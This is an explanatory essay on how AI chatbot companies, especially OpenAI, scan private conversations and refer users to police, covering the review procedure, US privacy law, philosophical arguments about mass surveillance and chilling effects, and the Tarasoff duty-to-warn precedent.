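# Monitoring private AI conversations to prevent violence

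## How AI companies read conversations and report users to the police

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to work, look things up and talk about their lives. The companies keep these conversations on their servers, where software can search them for signs of danger. If employees conclude that a user may be about to hurt someone, the company can tell the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice proactive referral.

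OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it reads conversations and reports users to the police, in the middle of a long blog post about users in mental distress. Al-Sibai, who quoted the passage for the technology site Futurism, described an angry public response. Six months after the disclosure, a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had earlier suspended that person's ChatGPT account but had not told the police. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

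Supporters of referral argue that some attackers reveal their plans before they act, and that the company may be the only one to see those plans in time. They want the company to warn the police when the threat is serious. Critics argue that a company can find those few people only by searching everyone else's private conversations. They expect the police to investigate innocent users, and many more users to stop speaking freely.

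These systems can reach a great many people. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) puts OpenAI's weekly users at more than one-tenth of the Earth's population, or upwards of 800 million people. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) lists therapy among the leading uses of AI and notes that chatbot transcripts lack the legal privilege of a therapist's notes. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a copyright lawsuit in which a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand twenty million conversations to the opposing lawyers. Some of the users had typed in their symptoms, debts and fears. Christakis observed that the law treats such a conversation as an ordinary business record, whatever the user took it to be.

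### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's notice *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) is the most detailed public description of the procedure. Suppose a man complains to ChatGPT over several evenings about the manager who dismissed him, then asks how to find out where she lives.

**Storage.** OpenAI's servers store his messages and the chatbot's replies. At this point the company is using them to produce answers, and no employee has read them. Every later step depends on this storage, but there are ways to avoid it. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware the company cannot see into. As Christakis noted, a company that cannot read a conversation cannot easily report it and cannot step in to prevent harm.

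**Automated detection.** OpenAI uses several kinds of software to check what users write and how they behave, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. OpenAI believes some risks show only in the pattern of a long conversation, or across several. The man's question about an address, for example, might look harmless by itself. If the software detects enough signs of risk, it flags the conversation, which sends it to a person.

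OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable violence. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself when a user appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account after several such endings, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

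**Human review.** A trained employee now reviews the passage that set off the flag, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the man's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people for this step because software can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. It limits reviewers' access to user data, keeps the work inside secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide that the man has broken OpenAI's rules, or pass the case on for closer study.

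**Account ban.** OpenAI bans users who seriously break its rules. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most cases, including most bans for violence, end here, and OpenAI tells nobody outside the company.

**Deeper investigation.** Investigators examine the small number of cases in which a reviewer has seen signs of serious real-world harm. They assess the overall risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria, which it has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Banning is a separate decision, so OpenAI can close an account without opening an investigation.

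**Referral.** OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is its referral threshold, the level and kind of risk at which a company tells the police. OpenAI applies the threshold somewhat flexibly because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the weapon or the date to a chatbot. The man in the example has named a target but no date, and it is impossible to tell from the notice how OpenAI would decide his case.

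The police may receive all or part of the conversation, along with account information, and can pass this material to prosecutors and courts. Cheon and colleagues treat this as a separate step because the company handed over the man's words to prevent a crime, while the state may now use them to punish him.

OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter amount to about one for every four million weekly users, based on Pfefferkorn's user figure. That ratio doesn't show how many conversations employees read in the process. Rijo noted that OpenAI did not break the referrals down by country or outcome, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. The company also has not said how many accounts it banned or how many chats it ended. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular statistics.

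### What separates referral from other disclosures

Cheon and colleagues define proactive referral as a company giving a state authority, usually the police, information from a user's private conversation with an AI, without a request from the state. This excludes reports about public posts, which were written for others to read, and reports that began with a tip from another user.

Compelled disclosure starts with the police rather than the company. They already have a suspect or a crime, and they bring the company a warrant, subpoena or court order that obliges it to hand over data. Under the request policy that OpenAI (2026) has applied since 1 January, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for other account data. OpenAI also promises to tell the user before it complies, unless the law forbids this or there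 are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. None of the six large US companies that Cheon and colleagues examined states whether it tells users, even afterwards, that it has referred them to the police.

Emergency requests fall between the two. The police ask for data without a court order, saying there is no time to get one, and the company decides whether to agree. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received, compared with 62 of the 75 requests it received for content.

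By contrast, US law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The table shows Rijo's figure for referrals alongside the counts on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Route | Who starts it | Is the company obliged? | OpenAI's latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive referral | The company | No | More than 200 referrals, July to September 2026 |
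| Compelled disclosure | The state | Yes, if the order is valid | 146 requests for content and 620 for other data, January to June 2026 |
| Emergency request | The state | No | 28 requests, January to June 2026 |
| Child sexual abuse report | The company | Yes | 126,597 reports, January to June 2026 |

OpenAI made more referrals to the police in three months than it received government requests for content in the previous six months, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ. If most referrals include some of the conversation, OpenAI now volunteers users' messages to governments more often than governments request them.

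Companies can also alert people other than the police. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In July 2026 the company extended these alerts to cases where it has closed a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In April, OpenAI announced that adults could name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if the user seems to need support. Cheon and colleagues distinguish such alerts from police referrals because the alerts mostly lead to care, whereas a referral can start a criminal investigation. The distinction matters most for people at risk of suicide, and as of August 2025 OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police.

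### The US emergency disclosure rule

The American law closest to the subject is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with early electronic messaging and data storage in mind. It forbids the providers it covers to disclose the contents of their customers' communications and then lists exceptions. The exception for emergencies is 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8). In the wording of the U.S. Code (2010), which FindLaw reproduces unchanged in its current text, a provider may disclose contents to a government body on these conditions:

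- the provider believes "in good faith" that there is an emergency;
- the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person;
- the danger requires disclosure "without delay";
- the communications relate to that emergency.

The test depends on what the provider honestly believes, so under this wording a disclosure can be lawful even if the user turns out to have been harmless. A threat to property does not meet the test, nor does a vague fear about what somebody might do one day, because the emergency must be too urgent to allow delay.

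The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, so one company can report a plan for murder and another can read the same plan and stay silent without either violating the Act. Other exceptions allow a provider to disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, or to give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that deliberately searches conversations might have trouble showing that it obtained what it found inadvertently.

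Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. It applies to services that carry electronic communications and to services that store or process data for the public, but a person typing to ChatGPT is writing to a machine rather than to another person. Pfefferkorn argues that this makes no difference, because courts have accepted for over twenty years that traffic between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication, and the same reasoning covers prompts and replies. She also found that a federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data, though she allows that he may have copied the paragraph from a template. Speakers at a 2026 privacy conference, whose discussion Perkins Coie summarised in *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, agreed that the Act probably applies to many chatbots. They conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions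 are technical and outdated.

If courts ruled that the Act does not apply, companies would have more freedom under federal law to report users, because the ban on disclosure would fall away along with its emergency exception. Users' constitutional protection is also unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. All of this is American law, whereas OpenAI's users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their contract with an Irish subsidiary, which operates under Irish law.

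### Terms for errors and side effects

A system that looks for dangerous people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is someone the company flags or reports who would not have attacked anyone, such as a novelist working out a murder scene or an employee raging about a manager. A false negative is an attacker whom the company neither flagged nor reported. With the same software and staff, a company that lowers its referral threshold will usually miss fewer attackers but report more harmless people.

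The harm from a false positive depends on whether the company refers the case to the police. If a reviewer reads the novelist's draft and dismisses the flag, the only harm is that a stranger has seen a private conversation. If the company refers her, police may come to her door. False positives are also hard to count, because once the police intervene, nobody can observe what the person would otherwise have done. Christakis wrote in June 2026 that companies' criteria, volumes and error rates were almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since disclosed a figure of 200 referrals, which partly shows the volume.

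A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or searches because someone may be watching. A new mother who has frightening thoughts of harming her baby, but no wish to act on them, might ask a chatbot whether such thoughts are common. If she believes the question could bring the police, she might not ask anyone. Believing that a report is possible can be enough to deter people, including those no reviewer would have referred to the police.

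Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its original purpose. Software that searches conversations for a planned shooting could also search them for drug sales or the organisers of an illegal protest. The company would need to change what the software looks for, but it would already have the stored conversations, reviewers and police contacts.

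## The argument that threat detection becomes mass surveillance

Few critics of referral deny that some users plan violence. They object to the search that finds those users. Several writers have made parts of the argument, and put together it runs like this:

1. To find the few users who are planning violence, a company must search the private conversations of all its users.
2. It searches them without any earlier reason to suspect them.
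3. It can pass what it finds to the police.
4. Once the system exists, the company or a government can turn it on other kinds of speech.
5. Therefore a system that detects threats in private conversations is a system of mass surveillance, whatever its builders intended.

Critics who conclude that threat detection becomes mass surveillance still have to show whom it harms and how. Airports search everyone too, and most travellers put up with it.

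### Why the company has to search everyone

A social media company can wait for complaints because other people see the posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist concluded that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. A company could limit its scan to accounts that had already broken its rules, but it would first have to identify those accounts.

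The nearest technical precedent is client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or laptop checks files for forbidden material and reports any matches. Apple proposed a version in August 2021 to find images of child sexual abuse. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers called the technique bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed", and argued that any country that bans bulk interception must ban client-side scanning too. Their description of the search also applies to monitoring on a chatbot company's servers, because in both cases software examines everybody's material to report a little of it. Much of the paper concerns how attackers could exploit a scanner inside a phone, and those dangers mostly don't apply to the company's servers.

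Defenders of monitoring can object to the word "surveillance". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines it as close and sustained attention to another person, chosen for a particular reason. Software that checks millions of conversations and flags very few of them does not give anyone that kind of attention. By this definition, surveillance begins only when an employee opens a conversation the software has flagged.

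### Whether a scan that nobody reads is an intrusion

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting communications in bulk, most of which no analyst would open. Philosophers then debated whether people lose privacy when their communications are collected but never read. Stahl (2016), in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere*, draws on the legal scholar Daniel Solove to distinguish capturing information from accessing it. People lose privacy on the control account when they lose control of their information, even if nobody looks at it, but on the access account they lose it only when somebody looks.

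In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), Macnish defends the access account with a story about a diary. A man leaves his diary in a café and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut. He had no control over the diary during that time, yet he has lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a government that collects messages without reading them has not violated anyone's privacy.

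Sorell (2018) applies similar reasoning to machines in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*. He argues that an algorithm cannot pry as a nosy investigator can, because it has no consciousness or curiosity. He compares unread data to letters that an earthquake has buried under rock. Their writer has lost control of them, but they stay private as long as nobody is likely to dig them up.

Macnish tries to rebut the philosopher Julie Inness's case for the control account. Inness imagines hiding under her bed from a peeping Tom. He sees nothing of her, so under the access account he only threatens her privacy, but Inness would call the episode an invasion. Macnish replies that the man invaded a private space by looking into the bedroom, but gained no private information by making her hide.

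Sorell's defence fits chatbots badly in two respects. First, he was writing mainly about telephone metadata, the record of which number called which and when, and he accepts that listening to the calls themselves is intrusive. A chatbot company's software scans the words. Second, the buried letters are safe because nobody is likely to read them, whereas the company scans conversations so that employees will read some of them. Once an employee opens a flagged conversation, its author has lost privacy on both accounts, even if she was only writing fiction. The two accounts differ over the conversations that the software scans but does not flag.

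Even there, the access account helps companies less than the diary story suggests. In another version, the stranger never opens the diary but pretends that she has, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has lost no privacy, yet Macnish thinks he is worse off than if she had read it and told no one. Losing control of the diary also exposes him to a new risk, because whoever holds it decides what happens to it and may profit, while he still bears the consequences.

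A correct report helps potential victims and a mistaken one harms the user, but the company decides whether to report. It has an incentive to report too much, because the public may blame it for an attack that it failed to report, while a mistaken report does it comparatively little harm. Geist recalls that critics warned of this incentive when Canada floated monitoring and reporting duties for online platforms in 2021. Techdirt argues that demands for liability led OpenAI to monitor chats and report users in the first place.

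Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it, so there is no need to choose between control and access. Cheon and colleagues, who apply the theory to referral, start from the principle that a company should use conversations only to answer the user. Scanning for threats changes that purpose, so the company has to justify the scan even if no human reads the result. They accept scanning to prevent abuse if the company discloses its scope and standards. Contextual integrity seems the most useful of the three approaches because it can explain why people tolerate a spam filter that processes every word of their email but object when similar software looks for reasons to call the police.

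### Whether it matters that the company is part of the conversation

Someone who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own software. The company needs the text to produce an answer, so it can fairly deny eavesdropping. If a man tells a friend he is going to kill his manager, the friend may call the police without anyone calling it spying.

American courts have not treated chatbots as confidants either. TechSpot reports that a federal judge in New York let prosecutors see conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had discussed possible fraud defences with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. But the ruling concerned what prosecutors may review, not whether a company may search its users' conversations for crimes.

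Geist finds it hard to see a difference between telling something to a chatbot and putting it in a search query, text message or email. Companies hold those too, and people still expect privacy safeguards for them. Abelson and colleagues judge whether a space is private by its purpose, regardless of its technology. So an encrypted messaging app is private, and a blog is public even if its owner runs it from home. A chatbot conversation that no other user can open looks private by that test.

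The same researchers recognised that scanning on a company's servers has one advantage over scanning on a phone, in that customers agree to it when they register. They added that companies doing this mostly searched material that users had shared with others, rather than material that belonged to a single account. Chatbot companies also search conversations that belong to a single account.

The comparison with the friend also only partly supports the company's position, because the man chose to tell his friend, whereas a chatbot user chose to tell software and not the employee who later reads the flagged passage. As a party to the conversation, the company has good grounds to process the user's words and to refuse to help with an attack. But it has to rely on the user's consent to show those words to staff or the police, and that consent is weak when the company has not published its criteria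 for a referral.

### Suspicion that comes from the search

Unlike a warrant, a referral starts with a search rather than a suspect. As Cheon and colleagues point out, the company searches by its own criteria and then suspects people based on what it finds. Critics of blanket searches say this treats innocent people as suspects and undermines the presumption of innocence.

Hadjimatheou (2014), in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, argues that authorities stigmatise people by singling them out, which a search of everyone does not do. A passenger whom guards pull from the airport queue has reason to feel accused, but people who walk through the scanner with everyone else do not. She also separates intruding on people from suspecting them. When the police tap a suspect's phone, they overhear his family without suspecting them of anything. On this view, a company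 that scanned only young men, or only users who mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, would treat people worse than one that scanned everybody.

She acknowledges some of the limits of her defence. Blanket searches intrude on far more innocent people than targeted ones do. She finds them easiest to justify when they enforce the rules of a particular activity, as speed cameras do for driving, and harder to justify when they enforce the criminal law in general. A company that scans conversations to ban people who use its chatbot to plan attacks is enforcing the rules of its own service. When it reports a user to the police, it is helping to enforce the general criminal law, where her defence is weaker.

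Hadjimatheou also thinks blanket searches are better at deterring wrongdoing than at detecting it. Airport screening deters people because nobody can board without passing through it, but someone planning a shooting can avoid chatbot monitoring by not mentioning the plan to a chatbot.

Once a company flags a conversation, it has singled a person out, and the quality of its evidence starts to matter. Hadjimatheou condemns a British counter-terrorism power that allowed the police to search people on a hunch. She cites figures from the campaign group Liberty showing that as few as 0.6% of those searches led to an arrest in 2008/9. By her reasoning, a company could scan everyone's conversations but could not report someone just because a conversation seemed vaguely alarming.

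### Judging people on thoughts

Sorell describes three zones that custom protects from uninvited observers: the body, the home and the mind. He considers the mind the most important because people need room to work out what they believe before they declare it. He thinks forcing them to think aloud is wrong.

Many people now do some of their thinking with a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compares the intimate detail in a chat thread to that in a handwritten diary. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) quotes Michael Price, a lawyer at an association of criminal defence lawyers, as saying that chat logs make a person's thought process and intentions "very plain".

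Some of what people write to AI systems is violent fiction or venting, and it can lead to police involvement. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Cheon and colleagues question whether threat laws apply to text written only to an AI, since some of those laws presuppose that another person received the threat or could have seen it.

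Supporters of referral can answer that nobody forced these users to disclose anything, and that a plan is more than a thought. Someone who writes "I've bought the gun and I know when she leaves work" is reporting things they have done, rather than expressing a feeling as in "I hate my manager", and the police would act on such a report if they found it in a letter. This reply is convincing when a user describes preparations. It is weaker when the user has only stated an intention, because it then depends on how often people who say such things go on to attack.

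Human review protects some novelists and angry employees from being mistaken for threats, but a reviewer has to read the surrounding conversation to tell fiction from a plan. A more careful check therefore exposes more of the user's private writing.

The reply is also a stronger justification for preventing an attack than for punishing the writer. Cheon and colleagues recommend separate legal controls on using a referred conversation to punish its author. They point to an American rule that keeps records of addiction treatment from being used against the patient without consent or a court order. A similar rule for chatbots would answer much of the objection, because the police could visit a man who had described an attack, but prosecutors could not readily charge him for the description.

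### The power to watch

Companies refer only a tiny share of conversations to the police. The rest stay on their servers, and the EFF warns that when a company stores a lot of data about its users, law enforcement will eventually seek it. The group wants the police to get a warrant before they see any chat. The EFF was writing about government demands, but referral gives the police the same kind of material without a judge's approval. Supporters of referral can reply that an emergency may leave no time for a judge, and that witnesses have never needed a warrant to report what they know.

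Even if the company reported only real dangers and the police never abused what they received, philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would still see a loss of freedom. They hold that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if he never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition domination. By his definition, one person dominates another when he can interfere, with impunity, in certain of the other's choices.

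*A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) extends the idea to people who never learn that they have lost their privacy and suffer no interference afterwards. According to *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016), Nissenbaum has used the idea against the view that laws should restrict only the use of data, not its collection.

Referral fits Pettit's definition fairly well, because the company decides by unpublished criteria and doesn't promise to tell users, who will find it hard to contest a decision they don't know about.

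Stahl nevertheless finds a gap in the republican argument, because watching someone never by itself gives the watcher the power to interfere. Other constraints, such as constitutional rights, can block the watcher, and if they are missing, their absence creates the domination, not the watching. Sorell accepts that American bulk collection dominated some people, but only a small fraction of the population, whereas the East German secret police dominated everyone. Hoye and Monaghan, however, argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that the power to watch has outgrown the traditional republican safeguards.

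On this reading, the domination argument supports published criteria, notice to users, a right of appeal and outside oversight more clearly than it supports an end to scanning. If companies and governments do not adopt those constraints, it becomes an argument for ending scanning.

Stahl prefers a different objection, that surveillance changes how citizens can deal with one another. Activists may need to deliberate with nobody else listening, even if they have no secrets. His point applies more naturally to group messages than to one person's conversation with an AI.

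### Turning the system on other speech

Abelson and colleagues wrote that "only policy decisions" prevented a scanner like Apple's from being extended to other material of interest to governments. They expected courts to order companies to block intimate images posted without consent, and copyright owners to sue to have infringing material blocked too.

Chatbot scanning would be easier to redirect than Apple's design, which could only match images against a list of known ones. Classifiers and reasoning models interpret text, so they could be set to look for new kinds of content.

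Monitoring could also spread to other services. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, observes that technology companies handle almost everything people write, so a duty to report worrying chatbot conversations would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. The police may also use the stored data for other purposes. The EFF describes keyword warrants, which require a search company to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase, and a chatbot company could receive the same demand.

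One reply is that almost any police power could expand, and that legislatures can write limits into law. Sorell rejects comparisons between American bulk collection and the East German secret police because their purposes differed. He argues that the American programme existed to find terrorists, while the East German secret police enforced political orthodoxy, and that an official who abuses a system for personal reasons does not change its purpose.

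In a later paper, *Privacy, Bulk Collection and "Operational Utility"*, Sorell acknowledges that security services also use bulk collection for purposes other than counter-terrorism. British law mentions the country's "economic well-being", a phrase he considers open to a disturbingly wide range of interpretations. His concession matters because he is sceptical of most privacy objections to bulk collection.

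The risk of function creep therefore depends on how firmly rules limit monitoring to its original purpose. OpenAI's limit to imminent and credible harm is a company policy, which it can change without legislative approval. A statute would be harder to change, though the British example suggests that a loosely worded one may not restrict much. The record of earlier scanning systems is better evidence of how often such limits fail than the mere possibility of failure.

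### People who stop asking for help

According to the EFF, people who feared exposure might stop asking a chatbot questions such as how to escape an abusive relationship or how to get abortion pills. Macnish explains why this can happen even if nobody reads the questions. In the panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, inmates could not tell whether the guard in the central tower was watching, so Bentham expected them to behave as though he always was. Users who know that a company scans conversations, but not what it looks for, are in a similar position.

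Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If people hide violent thoughts for the same reason, some will miss a chance to be talked out of them, and the company will lose the warning it was scanning for.

This effect has limits, and measuring its size would take experiments and surveys. Stahl observes that couples carry on intimate long-distance relationships over channels they know governments monitor. Hadjimatheou thinks authorities can calm many fears by explaining openly what they are doing and why. A company could do the same by publishing examples of what it would and would not report, although attackers could read them too.

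She adds that an unreasonable emotional reaction should carry less moral weight. That may be fair when someone only feels insulted by a search, but it is less convincing for someone like the new mother with frightening thoughts, who goes without help even if the company would never have reported her.

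## The argument for identifying people who say they intend to harm

Supporters of referral argue that it can protect people outside the conversation. In the earlier example, a man asks ChatGPT how to find the home of the manager who dismissed him. She doesn't know he is asking, so she can't stay with friends or call the police unless somebody warns her. If he means to kill her, supporters think her life matters far more than his wish to keep the conversation private.

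A user who says he intends to harm someone may not mean it. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, sees that doubt as a reason to report him. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, Zadig argues that a company aware of a threat has an obligation to act, "maybe not a legal one, but an ethical one", because its staff can't know what is happening behind the keyboard. OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion, and worries about how distressing a police interrogation is for someone who turns out to be harmless. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants the police to decide which threats are credible. The police would need to see users' messages to do that, so his rule would protect more victims but also expose more harmless users to police scrutiny.

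### What a human confidant would do

Suppose the man had told a friend instead. Most people would expect the friend to do something, even if he had promised to keep the secret, and would blame him if he kept quiet and the manager died. Supporters of referral ask why anyone should expect less of a company that received the same message.

One answer is that the friend can do more. He knows how the man talks when angry. He can ask the man whether he is serious, or go round and take away the gun, and he might call the police only if that failed. A reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript from a stranger. Zadig's team tries to make up for this by finding out where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he has the means to carry out the threat. That should make reports more accurate, but it extends the company's inquiry well beyond the conversation.

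Marple thinks a chatbot conversation is in some ways easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text. He also warns of false positives, including researchers who invent convincing threats to test the chatbot. In the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), the Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez says current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm.

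### Acting on text the company already holds

OpenAI already stores and scans conversations. In 2025 it also set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where its software alerts staff to worrying activity, according to The Star. Supporters can argue that telling the police after such an alert adds little intrusion, and none for nearly all users, because OpenAI would scan those users' messages anyway and will not report them to the police.

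For the few people the company reports, though, it adds a great deal, since the police may question or detain them. The argument also works only for a company that would scan chats anyway, perhaps to catch fraud. It can't justify starting a scan to find people to report. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that mandatory disclosure is an especially hard question where a company doesn't already screen chats. She called forcing such a company to build a surveillance system "probably a bridge too far", though she finds the risk of AI helping someone commit mass murder hard to dismiss.

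A company's servers hold admissions of tax evasion and drug use as well as threats of violence, so possessing the text does not settle what the company should report. If it should report only violence, the reason must be the seriousness of violence, and that reason would apply equally to a company that had only just received the message.

### Responsibility for staying silent

People usually judge failing to prevent a killing less harshly than helping with it. An AI company can't always claim to be a bystander, because its chatbot may have answered the killer's questions. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's leaders apologised for not alerting the authorities. The government of British Columbia and the victims' families have sued the company.

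A company can apologise without conceding a legal duty, however. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

Marple sees a conflict of interest when OpenAI reports a user, because it may have to give the police evidence that its own product made the danger worse. That gives OpenAI a reason to report too little, whereas critics of such reports fear that public blame will make companies report too much. Outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger while the reporting criteria remain secret.

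### The Tarasoff case

American judges had to weigh confidentiality against protecting a life long before chatbots existed. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court was deciding only whether a lawsuit could go ahead, so it assumed that the victim's parents' allegations were true.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided with two psychiatrists that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and wrote to the campus police asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's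 superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered the destruction of the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and told staff to take no steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October he killed her.

In the best-known precedent for reporting threats, Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a therapist told the police in 1969 that his patient intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, but the patient still killed her. The majority of the California Supreme Court allowed her parents to sue the therapists for failing to warn her or someone likely to tell her, but dismissed the claims against the police. A company that reports threats only to the police is relying on the same step that failed to protect Tarasoff.

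Under American common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn the people it endangers. Courts make exceptions where there is a special relationship, and the majority held that a therapist has one with a patient. It cited earlier rulings that held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have determined this by the standards of the profession, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, he might warn the victim, notify the police or do something else.

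The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. In an earlier case, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a dangerous sex offender. The majority saw no contradiction, because a warning does not take away the patient's liberty.

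The judges accepted that therapy encourages patients to voice violent thoughts and that patients carry out few of their threats, so they said a therapist should not routinely reveal threats. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but it allowed a therapist to break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and required him to do so discreetly and keep as much private as he could.

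Justice Clark, joined by one colleague, predicted that the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that some potentially violent people would avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them, that others would withhold information the therapist needed, and that a warning would destroy the trust of those who did speak. Clark also thought that therapists afraid of lawsuits would, when in doubt, warn too often or commit harmless patients to hospital. The majority considered the prediction speculative, noting that a similar one by psychiatrists in an earlier case had apparently not come true. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects of Tarasoff laws.

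Justice Mosk agreed that a therapist who has predicted violence must act on the prediction. But he rejected liability for failing to predict violence, which he thought would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

### How California narrowed the duty

The 1976 ruling revised an earlier one. Weinstock, Vari and colleagues (2006) explain in *Back to the Past in California* that the court's first decision, in 1974, had required therapists to warn. After psychiatrists and the police protested, the judges reheard the case and replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect, which therapists could meet in ways other than warning.

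The Supreme Court of California further limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors from the offender's mother. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone about nonspecific threats against nonspecific victims.

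A 1985 California statute set a similar limit on therapists' liability. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) states that a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims. A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police cannot be sued for failing to protect. In 2004, two appeal rulings treated telling both as the only acceptable response. The legislature reversed that reading in 2006, and in 2012 it deleted the words "duty to warn" without changing the substance of the law.

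California therapists nevertheless have a firmer duty to report to the police than Tarasoff gave them. According to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide from a therapists' association, a separate law gives them 24 hours to report the identity of a patient who makes a serious threat of violence. State laws vary widely. In 2006 Weinstock and colleagues counted 27 states with a Tarasoff-type statutory duty, nine that allowed warnings without requiring them, 13 with no definitive law and one, Virginia, that rejected the duty.

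The man who names his former manager would probably meet California's test, but a user who writes about shooting people at a school without saying which one might not. The therapist's duty therefore covers planned revenge better than it covers the mass shootings that led to much of the demand for referral. OpenAI's threshold is broader, since the company may report a user who never identifies a target.

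Weinstock and colleagues also describe two cases in which police who received Tarasoff warnings arrested patients for making criminal threats, although the patients were already in locked psychiatric wards. Confinement had dealt with the immediate danger, and the warning became the basis for a prosecution. Cheon and colleagues address the same problem by proposing to restrict the use of referred conversations as evidence.

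### Whether a company resembles a therapist

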